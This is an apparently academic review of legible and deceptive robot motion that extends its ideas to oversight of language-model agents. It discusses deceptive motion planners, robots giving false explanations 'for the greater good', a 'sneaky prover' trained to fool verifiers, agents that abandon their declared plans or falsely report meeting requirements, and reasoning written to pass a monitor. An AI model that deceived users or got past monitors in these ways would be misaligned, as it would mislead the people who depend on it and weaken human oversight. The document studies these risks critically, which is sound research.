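Suppose there is a third object at (0, 10), between the other two. A person who expects signals thinks the hand will pass through (3, 4), (0, 4) or (−3, 4), depending on the goal. To keep the numbers simple, suppose each unit of distance between the hand and one of these points divides that goal's probability by e.

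| Robot's goal and path | Observer who expects efficiency | Observer who expects signals |
|---|---|---|
| Right object, straight path through (1.2, 4) | Right 0.48, middle 0.36 | Right 0.34, middle 0.63 |
| Right object, detour through (3, 4) | Right 0.71, middle 0.23 | Right 0.95, middle 0.05 |
| Middle object, straight path through (0, 4) | Middle 0.40 | Middle 0.91 |

A straight path to the object on the right misleads an observer who expects signals, because they reason that a robot going there would have swung wider. The same observer easily recognizes a straight path to the middle object, because they take the lack of a swing as evidence for it. A robot that wrongly assumes people expect signals would therefore rate its straight path to the middle object as clear, even though an observer who expects efficiency would give that object a probability of only 0.40.

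If the robot knows that the person expects signals, it can save effort with a smaller swing. If the person knows that too, they will read more into small swings, and so on. In this recursion problem, each side's best choice depends on how many steps the other has reasoned through, and nothing in the motion shows where the reasoning should stop.

Sreedharan and colleagues stop the recursion by assuming that the person has no expectations about the robot's ability to model them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sophisticated observer, who notices an odd movement, looks for a reason and finds that the goal explains it. The paper's planner still uses the original model, in which the observer only compares efficiency. That model is reasonable for someone meeting the robot for the first time. For a regular user, the robot should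 at least exaggerate its movements consistently, so that the person can learn what the exaggerations mean.

### How people learn a robot's objective

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested several models of how people learn what a robot is trying to achieve. Their simulated self-driving car chose which traffic scenes to demonstrate in order to show people how it trades safety against efficiency. Cautious and aggressive cars drive alike on an empty road, so people learn little from watching that scene. They learn much more from watching the car cut in front of another.

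To choose scenes, the car needs a model of the learner. An exact learner rules out any objective for which the observed path isn't the very best one, and a single scene was enough to teach this learner everything. People can't make such fine distinctions, so Huang and colleagues also modeled approximate learners. These use the distance d between the path they saw and the best path under a candidate objective. Some keep the candidate only if d is below a threshold. Others reduce its probability gradually:

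P(path | objective) ∝ exp(−λd).

The distance could be the difference in reward, the average physical distance between the paths, or whether they followed the same strategy, such as merging in front.

After excluding people who failed an attention question, the researchers had data from 161 participants. Each watched scenes chosen for one type of learner, then tried to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new scenes. People did best with the scenes chosen for a learner who uses physical distance and a threshold, and significantly better than with the single scene chosen for the exact learner (p = 0.025). This p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because the researchers picked the best of five approximate models and then tested it on the same data. The choice of distance measure had only a marginal effect (p = 0.07), and the use of a threshold had no significant effect.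 The study shows which model chose the most useful examples, but not necessarily how people reason.

Scenes chosen by the best model didn't significantly outperform randomly chosen ones either (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither, which none of the models predicted.

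The researchers therefore added scenes until the car had shown every strategy. The best model then did better than random scenes (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple tests). The separate effect of adding these scenes is less certain. The reported p-value is 0.07, but the reported F statistic of 1.82 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18, unless 1.82 is really a t statistic.

### Correcting the model or the person

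A robot can learn its observer model from people's guesses, as SLOT-V does from labeled movements, but the same wrong guesses can have different causes. If only 53 percent of people recognize the goal of the sideways detour, the observers may be watching from the side, or from above with almost no attention. Lifting the hand would help only the people at the side, so the robot needs to try different movements to tell which assumption is wrong.

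A robot that adapts to one person avoids averaging over people who reason differently, but it has little data to learn from. After 30 guesses, an estimated success rate of 53 percent is still uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* describes a system by Fujioka and colleagues that estimates a person's understanding during an encounter and adjusts the robot's signals. The adaptive robots in the hallway study responded only to where the person walked. They seemed more competent than the robot with a fixed side, but people didn't move significantly more smoothly around them. One person complained that the fixed robot "didn't adapt to my walking style."

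The person can also learn how the robot moves, which researchers call familiarization. In the HERB study, people watched 13 example reaches, and their accuracy rose from 62 to 77 percent with the standard cost function and from 34 to 48 percent with the less natural one. With the standard movements, they reached 84 percent in situations they had already seen but didn't improve for bottle positions at the edge of the range. With the less natural movements, accuracy was lower after 29 examples than after 13. When the standard movement was among the options, people still chose it more often (48 percent) than the one they had been taught (43 percent).

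Familiarization can also make people too confident. Sixteen people stood as close to the real HERB as they thought was safe, before and after watching the examples. Afterward they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half of them stood where the arm could have hit them. The increase in people standing too close was marginally significant (p = 0.059). Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance. The study tested whether people could predict a movement, not infer a goal, so it doesn't show whether training helps people read exaggerated motion.

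### Planning for doubt about the observer

A robot that doesn't know which observer it has can choose a movement that works for several. Yammanuru and colleagues plan for people who each see only part of the route. For people the robot wants to inform, their planner maximizes

Σ weight of observer · legibility of the part that observer sees.

The same formula could also handle one person whose position is unknown, with each weight being the probability of a position. In the viewpoint table, if the person is equally likely to be watching from above or from the side, the sideways detour averages 0.73 and the combined movement 0.79. The combined path is 14 percent longer, however, which may outweigh the gain.

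An average can also hide the robot's failure to inform one observer. The sideways detour averages 0.73 even though a person at the side learns almost nothing from it. Maximizing the lower of the two probabilities would favor the combined movement, but a robot that plans for every unlikely observer will exaggerate more than most people need. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues describe earlier work in which Faria and colleagues also planned for several observers and tested the result with simulated videos.

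Huang and colleagues' simulations support choosing a model that works reasonably well for many observers. They tested scenes chosen for one type of learner on all the other types. Scenes chosen using physical distance taught the widest range of learners well, and physical distance was also the distance measure that worked best with real people.

When no movement is clear to all the likely observers, the robot can speak. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a planner by Dadvar and colleagues that treats people as "noisy sensors" who may miss or misunderstand a signal, and searches for the best combination of movement and explicit messages. In the example, the robot could speak whenever its best movement leaves a likely observer below 0.7. It would then tell the person at the side which object it was reaching for, since even the combined movement gives them only 0.65.

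A robot also needs an observer model when it speaks. "The one on the left" refers to different objects for people on opposite sides of the table, and "the blue cup" helps only if the person can see the color. The distracted pedestrians in the hallway study were listening to a recording through earbuds, so they might have missed a spoken message while still responding to the robot's early move to one side.

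## Can the same methods be used to mislead?

Reversing the sign of a legible planner's objective turns it into a deceptive planner. Instead of raising the probability that the observer gives to the robot's true goal, the planner lowers it:

minimize ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) dt.

In the example with objects at (3, 10) and (−3, 10), the planner now pushes every waypoint to the left, toward the wrong object. When the hand follows a path through (−3, 4), the true goal has a probability of about 0.08 at that point. The observer favors the wrong object until the hand crosses the midline at (0, 7), 69 percent of the way along the path. The path scores about 0.3 for legibility, compared with 0.70 for the straight path.

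In this example, the robot needs a longer detour to mislead the observer than to inform them. The legible path is 5 percent longer than the straight path, while the deceptive path is 29 percent longer because the hand has to come back across the table.

### How people design deceptive motion

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing that the robot is not moving toward its actual goal. They developed a planner for such motion in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). The same team's *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) also tests what happens when a robot deceives someone repeatedly.

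They first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a point robot on a screen. The novices mostly headed for the wrong object and turned away at the end, often after circling it as if hovering. Most thought the robot should move fast at the end, before an observer could react. The animator had the robot line up with the wrong object, approach it and turn away just before reaching it.

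The observer model can reproduce the main strategies. The table gives the share of the novices' two-goal designs that used each one.

| Strategy | What the planner does | Share of designs |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating | Maximizes the probability of the wrong goal | 67% |
| Switching | Maximizes the probability of each goal in turn | 14% |
| Staying ambiguous | Minimizes the difference between the goals' probabilities | About 5% |

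In another 7 percent of the designs, the robot took an ordinary path to the wrong object before going to the right one. With only two goals, exaggerating is the same as minimizing the probability of the true goal. With more goals, the planner also has to choose which wrong goal to suggest.

### How well the strategies worked

Dragan and colleagues showed 313 people part of a point robot's path and asked them to guess its goal. Exaggerating misled people most, followed by staying ambiguous and then switching (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The model had predicted that exaggerating would work best. Switching may have done worse partly because of where the researchers cut the videos. Many people were also sure that the ambiguous robot was heading for one particular object, although it was moving straight up the middle.

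In a separate test with 234 people, the planner's exaggerated path misled them about as well as the animator's, although the test of equivalence was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A novice's hovering path misled people better than either near the end, when 65 percent of those who saw the planner's smoother path had recognized the true goal.

The method also worked with a real robot arm, whose deceptive motion misled online viewers far more often than its predictable motion (120 people, p < 0.0001). Some viewers explained that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot were reaching for the other bottle. Viewers assume that the robot moves efficiently, which is why exaggerated motion can both inform and mislead them. Even when the arm changed direction, some decided it was only adjusting its grasp.

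The diffusion model that can be adjusted from legible to ambiguous motion could probably produce deceptive motion too. Shi and colleagues suggest that intentional ambiguity could be useful in adversarial situations. But their scores are lowest for paths that make the true goal seem unlikely, rather than for paths that make the two goals seem equally likely. The setting they call most ambiguous may therefore send the robot toward the wrong object.

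### What happened to trust

In a game, 12 people tried to guess which of two bottles a robot was reaching for and take that bottle before the robot did. After two practice rounds with predictable motion, the robot deceived them. They then rated it as a better adversary (p < 0.001) and less trustworthy (p < 0.01). They also rated it as more engaging, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. The increase in perceived intelligence was not significant even before correction.

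Seven people thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, three thought the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand. One person's trust didn't fall, because he felt the robot had played by the rules. Others agreed but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them. The study had no comparison group that played a third honest round, so it can't separate the effect of deception from the effect of losing.

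### Deceiving the same person again

If a robot always exaggerates its motion toward the wrong one of two objects, a person can learn to choose the other. Dragan and colleagues therefore modeled repeated deception as a game in which the robot chooses whether to mislead and the person chooses whether to believe it. The robot's best strategy is to mislead at random half the time, because the person then has no rule that beats guessing.

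They tested this with 51 people over six rounds. Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, while ambiguous motion fooled about 40 percent. By the last round, ambiguous motion was significantly more deceptive than exaggeration (p < 0.01). A mixed strategy, which started with deception and then varied between deceptive and legible motion, misled people most overall. Part of its advantage may come from the sequence used, since the motion was deceptive in four of the six rounds and anyone who always believed the robot would have been wrong in all four.

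Even occasional deception makes an assistive robot's legible motion less useful. If the robot misleads someone in one reach out of ten, its swing toward an object correctly indicates its target only nine times out of ten, no matter how wide the swing is.

### Plans that hide a goal

In planning, hiding the goal is called goal obfuscation. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) calls a plan k-ambiguous if, when it ends, at least k goals still fit everything the observer has seen. Legible planning instead reduces the number of goals that fit.

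A plan that hides the robot's goal can still reveal it to an observer who has the same planning program. Suppose a robot fetches a bottle by a route that would also make sense for fetching a cup. The observer could run the program with the cup as the goal, see that it produces a different route, and conclude that the goal is the bottle. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore call a plan secure only if the observer would see the same thing whichever possible goal was the real one.

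A robot may also need to inform one person while hiding its goal from another. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that delivers two of four packages, which makes six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. An ally can tell which factory each loaded package came from, but an adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the ally knows exactly which pair it has, while the adversary still has six possibilities. If it loads one from each factory, the ally has four possibilities left.

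Kulkarni and colleagues score such plans by

(goals left for the adversary − goals left for the ally) / (number of possible goals − 1).

Loading both packages from factory A scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the best possible result. Loading one from each factory scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

The researchers' first planning method finds the best score for a fixed number of steps, but it couldn't handle the three most complex types of problem. A faster search finds plans that leave the adversary with at least k possible goals for the robot and the ally with at most j. On the complex problems, its average scores were between 0.24 and 0.36, and it ran out of time on 7 of 90 problems. The researchers didn't test either method with people.

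If all the goals are equally likely at the start, the method guarantees that the adversary's chance of identifying the right one is at most 1/k. But this assumes that the adversary treats every goal that fits the observations as equally likely, which a person who expects efficiency doesn't do. In the two-object example, a hand at (3, 4) could still reach either object, yet the observer model gives the one on the right a probability of 0.92. The method also requires the two observers to perceive different things and the robot to know what each perceives.

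At home, a robot could use this approach to protect the privacy of the person it serves, for example when it fetches medication from a drawer whose contents the person knows but a visitor doesn't. The planner by Yammanuru and colleagues (2026), which adds up legibility over several observers, could do something similar if the visitor had a negative weight. But this would reward the robot for actively misleading the visitor, which is more than privacy requires.

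### Explanations that are false

The model reconciliation algorithm requires every correction to the person's model to be true. Without that requirement, the algorithm could select any change that makes the plan look optimal, including a false one.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives an example from a search-and-rescue mission. A teammate asks why the robot is taking a roundabout route. The true explanation is that rubble blocks several places, and the robot would have to list them all. It could instead falsely claim that one door is blocked, which is shorter and makes the route seem sensible.

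A true explanation can also leave someone with a false belief. If Fetch explains only that it has to tuck its arm before driving, the person may still believe its torso stays raised. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that such minimal explanations could count as lies by omission, but reserves the word "lie" for information the robot knows to be false.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online to judge misleading behavior in a rescue team. Different groups judged cases where a person misled another person, a robot misled a person, or a person misled a robot. The behaviors were sending a teammate elsewhere with false information, giving a false explanation, and blocking a teammate's route to get them to open a locked door.

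Opinions on misleading others were divided, with many people clearly for or against it. Overall, people judged a robot that misled a person much as they judged a person who did so, and they were more accepting of misleading a robot. Support for false explanations fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot.

The questions may have encouraged people to agree, because each statement included a justification, such as better team performance. The statement about blocking a route also referred to "untrue information," although the teammate received none. The participants imagined a rescue, so their answers don't show what people would accept from a robot they depend on every day.

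### Misleading by accident

Motion can mislead people even if the planner never considered them. In the tea-order study, for example, some people thought the robot was trying to trick them. If a vase forces the arm to pass through (−3, 4) on its way to the object on the right, the true goal's probability is still 0.08, but the planner didn't choose the path to lower that probability.

An observer often can't tell intended deception from accidental deception, since five of the 12 people in the bottle game didn't recognize that the robot's deception was intentional. The planner's objective distinguishes the two, and an engineer can inspect it. Dragan points out that the mathematics of deception can also help a robot avoid deceiving by accident. Before moving past the vase, the robot could calculate that its path suggests the wrong object and tell the person which one it is reaching for.

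### When deception might be acceptable

Deception is easiest to defend in games such as soccer and squash, where players expect feints from their opponents. Military uses also involve opponents, but the people deceived haven't agreed to take part. In *Acting Deceptively* (2011), Wagner and Arkin use game theory to develop an algorithm that determines whether deception is warranted in a social situation. Even when there is a strategic reason to deceive someone, that person may not consider it acceptable.

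Deceiving someone for their own benefit is harder to justify. Dragan and colleagues mention tricking patients into using more force during physical therapy. A utilitarian could defend this if it helps patients recover, while a Kantian would consider any lie wrong.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such cases with medicine, where an ancient Hippocratic text advised doctors to conceal most things from patients. Support for withholding the truth has since fallen considerably among both doctors and patients. Even placebos are justified only when the condition responds well to them, the alternatives are ineffective or risky, and the patient strongly needs some prescription. Placebos also depend on trust, which declines as people learn about the practice.

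The comparison has limits. Patients generally understand that the relationship is unequal and expect to regain their independence when treatment ends. Someone who uses an assistive robot usually has no such understanding, and a person with a permanent disability may need the robot's help for life. It is also unclear what it would mean to agree in advance to be deceived. A patient might accept that a therapy robot will sometimes understate how hard they are pushing, but that agreement wouldn't cover false explanations of what a robot is doing in their kitchen.

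Anyone who argues that a lie serves the greater good also assumes that the robot is right about what is good for the person. An assistive robot is often unsure even which cup the person wants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false explanation saves someone 5 seconds of listening but keeps them from noticing a mistake that wastes 60 seconds. The lie then loses time on average if the plan is wrong more than about 8 percent of the time, even before counting any loss of trust. The person also loses the chance to object.

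## Do these ideas carry over to software and language-model agents?

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions as well as words. A coding agent edits files and runs tests, while a computer-use agent clicks and types in a browser or on a desktop. Each of these actions is a tool call. Much like someone using an assistive arm, the user has given a short instruction and can't see how the agent has interpreted it.

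Most of the terms translate directly.

| Assistive robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Goal, such as the bottle | The agent's reading of the request |
| Trajectory | Sequence of tool calls and edits |
| Observer beside the table | User who sees part of that sequence, often afterward |
| Cost of a path | Time, money and possible damage |
| Legible swing to one side | Early step that fits only one reading |

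"Legibility" often has a broader meaning for software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for the ability to represent an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms people can understand. An agent could meet that standard with a clear report written after the work is finished, when it is too late for the user to object.

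Formal methods for legible and explicable behavior still seem to apply mostly to robots and classical planners. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) comes close to what software agents need. It argues that a planner should evaluate its plans from the viewpoint of an observer whose model of the planner may be wrong. Someone who doesn't know which tools an agent has is such an observer.

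A language model might itself be able to maintain the observer model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model should track what a user knows and misunderstands, then use this to help the user understand the model. It could track this implicitly, by remembering that the user didn't know a term, or explicitly, by keeping a graph of the user's knowledge.

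Seeing only part of an agent's work can give a user false confidence. In a maze from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, an observer can keep correctly predicting that the agent will move down while believing it is somewhere else. Similarly, a user may correctly predict each time that a coding agent will edit another file but misunderstand why it is making the edits.

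### Cleaning up a project folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up the project folder." This could mean deleting files nobody needs, sorting the files into subfolders or tidying the code. The agent has adopted the second reading, and the user considers all three equally likely. The table gives invented probabilities of an agent starting with each step under each reading. The score comes from *Legible Shared Autonomy*, with the adopted reading in place of the inferred goal.

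| First step | If deleting | If sorting | If tidying code | User's belief in "sorting" afterward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Delete duplicate files | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.24 | −1.1 |
| Create empty subfolders | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| Move every file into subfolders | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 2.3 |

Listing the files reveals nothing. Deleting duplicates has a negative score because it suggests the wrong reading. It may also be hard to undo. Creating empty subfolders reveals about as much as moving every file, but the user can reverse it in seconds, while moving the files could break programs that rely on their old locations.

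File operations, unlike an arm's path, have no natural length from which to calculate these probabilities, so a designer would have to estimate them, for example by asking people what they would expect.

The informative step also helps only if the user sees it in time. An agent could create the subfolders and move 400 files within a second, so it would have to pause after the first step. It can decide whether to pause the same way a robot decides whether to ask a question. The agent could also write "I'll sort the files by type and delete nothing," which takes a few seconds to read and rules out more misunderstandings than the empty subfolders do. A robot arm has the advantage that the person is often already watching it move. A software agent usually communicates in text, so it has less need to signal through its actions if the text is accurate.

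### Where the match fails

People can find a software agent's individual steps too quick to follow and the whole task too long to watch. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, note that agents' tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. Many developers keep runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

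Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of checking. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

A request also has too many possible readings to list. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan and actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State and which day's ticket price to use. Three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and they disagreed about whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price.

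Some participants also changed what they wanted after seeing partial results. In an assistance game, the person knows the objective from the start, so the model doesn't describe these users well.

Finally, an agent's stated plan may not match what it does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether every declared step appeared in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. According to the abstract, 22 to 45 percent of runs kept to the plan on three of the four sets of tasks, but the detailed results include figures as low as 12 percent. On the fourth set, 42 to 68 percent of runs did.

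Models were least likely to follow long plans. On one set of web tasks, a model kept to 39 percent of its plans with four or five steps and 10 percent of those with eight to ten. An agent may have a good reason to leave a plan, such as discovering that a step is unnecessary, but doing so makes a preview less informative. Software can enforce the plan's structure instead of relying on the model to follow it. Enforcement raised the success rate from 48 to 92 percent in simulated household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent in software repairs.

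### Plan previews, checkpoints and interruption

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends several ways to keep users in control. In a plan preview, the agent shows what it intends to do before it does anything consequential. In step confirmation, it asks for approval when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside its usual scope. Interruption lets the user pause the agent or take over.

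Previews did little to help people notice bad plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). The study had 248 people use a simulated assistant for six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Depending on their group, they could edit the assistant's plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. Three of the plans were flawed. Among people who couldn't edit them, only 3 to 21 percent distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the plan.

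Editing made good plans worse. The three correct plans' average quality scores fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. One flawed plan improved from 2.0 to about 2.4. It put two actions into a single step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, and users had to know this to recognize the mistake.

Having people approve each action significantly improved results on only one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the assistant often picked an unsuitable itinerary. The share of correct results on that task rose from about 5 to about 22 percent. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date. People's difficulty in judging a plausible plan may have changed less.

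Zhou and colleagues tested when an agent should stop for confirmation. Their program places checkpoints to minimize the expected time for checking, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work that followed. In their shopping task, each of eight steps had an 87.5 percent chance of being right and took 20 seconds to redo. If redone steps are always right, checking only at the end means redoing 3.4 steps on average. Adding a check after step four reduces this to 2.2 steps, which saves 24 seconds. The extra check therefore saves time overall if it takes less than that, even before counting the time saved in finding the error.

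In the experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checkpoints and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end. Checkpoints shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

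This is good evidence that checkpoints can help people catch errors sooner and save time. But six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to check carefully. They might approve checkpoints with less thought if the agent were nearly always right.

There is less evidence about interruption. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people said that being able to take over left them unsure when to check. Interruption also has different consequences for software. A robot arm that stops halfway is still holding the cup, but an agent that stops halfway through sorting a folder may leave files in two places, and it can't take back an email it has already sent.

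### Progress displays and finished work

Magentic-UI lists each action with a description and often a screenshot, and summarizes groups of actions. With this display, people and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three worked out the correct answer.

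Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then gave 12 people finished tasks and three alternative displays. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

A clear process can show what an agent is trying to do without showing whether the agent did it correctly. Legible motion had the same limit when people supervised the robot arm that placed shapes into holes.

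In a final study, 12 new people compared the standard display with one that linked the requirements and assumptions to the agent's actions.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who caught an error did so about 15 percent sooner with the new display, but the confidence interval for this effect includes zero. People using the new display were also more confident when they were wrong. The green check marks may have contributed, because they were based on the agent's own account and appeared even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

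These results make it doubtful that the Singapore Consensus's advice to combine plan summaries, tool records and compliance indicators would be enough. Following it might make an agent's work easier to navigate without helping people judge that work.

Passing a test can be just as misleading. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers plan with agents, restrict them in advance, monitor them and review their work afterward. Because generated code is hard to review, some developers treat test results as a guarantee that it is correct.

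In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that guarantee fails. They gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, but people fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

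People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An interface that treats a lack of input as inattention could therefore interrupt people when they are checking most carefully.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. An occasional warning may not, therefore, keep someone alert for long.

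### Training for checkable answers

A developer can also train a language model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with three roles:

1. **Verifier.** A small model learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. **Helpful prover.** A model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
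3. **Sneaky prover.** A model learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

The training repeats these steps, so the verifier learns from mistakes designed to fool it. The verifier stands in for a human observer, like the network that Zhao and colleagues trained for robot motion, but it judges whether an answer is right instead of inferring a goal.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore taught one model to help human checkers and another to mislead them, just as the same mathematics can produce both legible and deceptive motion.

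Training a model to produce solutions that a small verifier can check may make it less accurate, because it can't use every solution open to a model trained only to be right. As with a robot's detour to make its goal legible, any loss of accuracy brings no benefit if nobody uses the information.

Later work has paid more attention to the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts.

### Written reasoning as a window on intent

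Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. In the folder example, the agent might write "the user probably wants the old drafts gone" before it deletes anything. A person or a monitoring program could read this and stop the deletion. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including Dragan, call this kind of monitoring a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025).

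*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarizes the case for reading these steps. If a task is hard enough, the model has to work through it in writing, so it can't easily leave its reasoning out. Written reasoning is therefore more like functional motion, which reveals the goal because the arm has to reach it, than like a plan summary, which a model produces for the user.

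The advantage could disappear if developers change the rewards used in training or build models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. A model trained to write reasoning that passes a monitor's checks might also learn to write reassuring text without changing its actions.

The paper proposes tracking such changes by having a language model rate the text's legibility, meaning that a reader can follow the reasoning, and its coverage, meaning that it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. These ratings are easy to collect, but they depend on the model that gives them. A language model might follow text that people can't, so a good rating doesn't guarantee that a human reviewer would understand the text.

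Even reasoning that accurately describes an agent's beliefs may not predict what it will do. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in text-based grid worlds, estimating their beliefs from their reports and internal activity. The agents often represented the situation more reliably than their actions suggested, and changes in their beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the actions they preferred. A user could therefore know what an agent believes about a folder and still fail to predict its next command.

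Written reasoning appears to be becoming less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.
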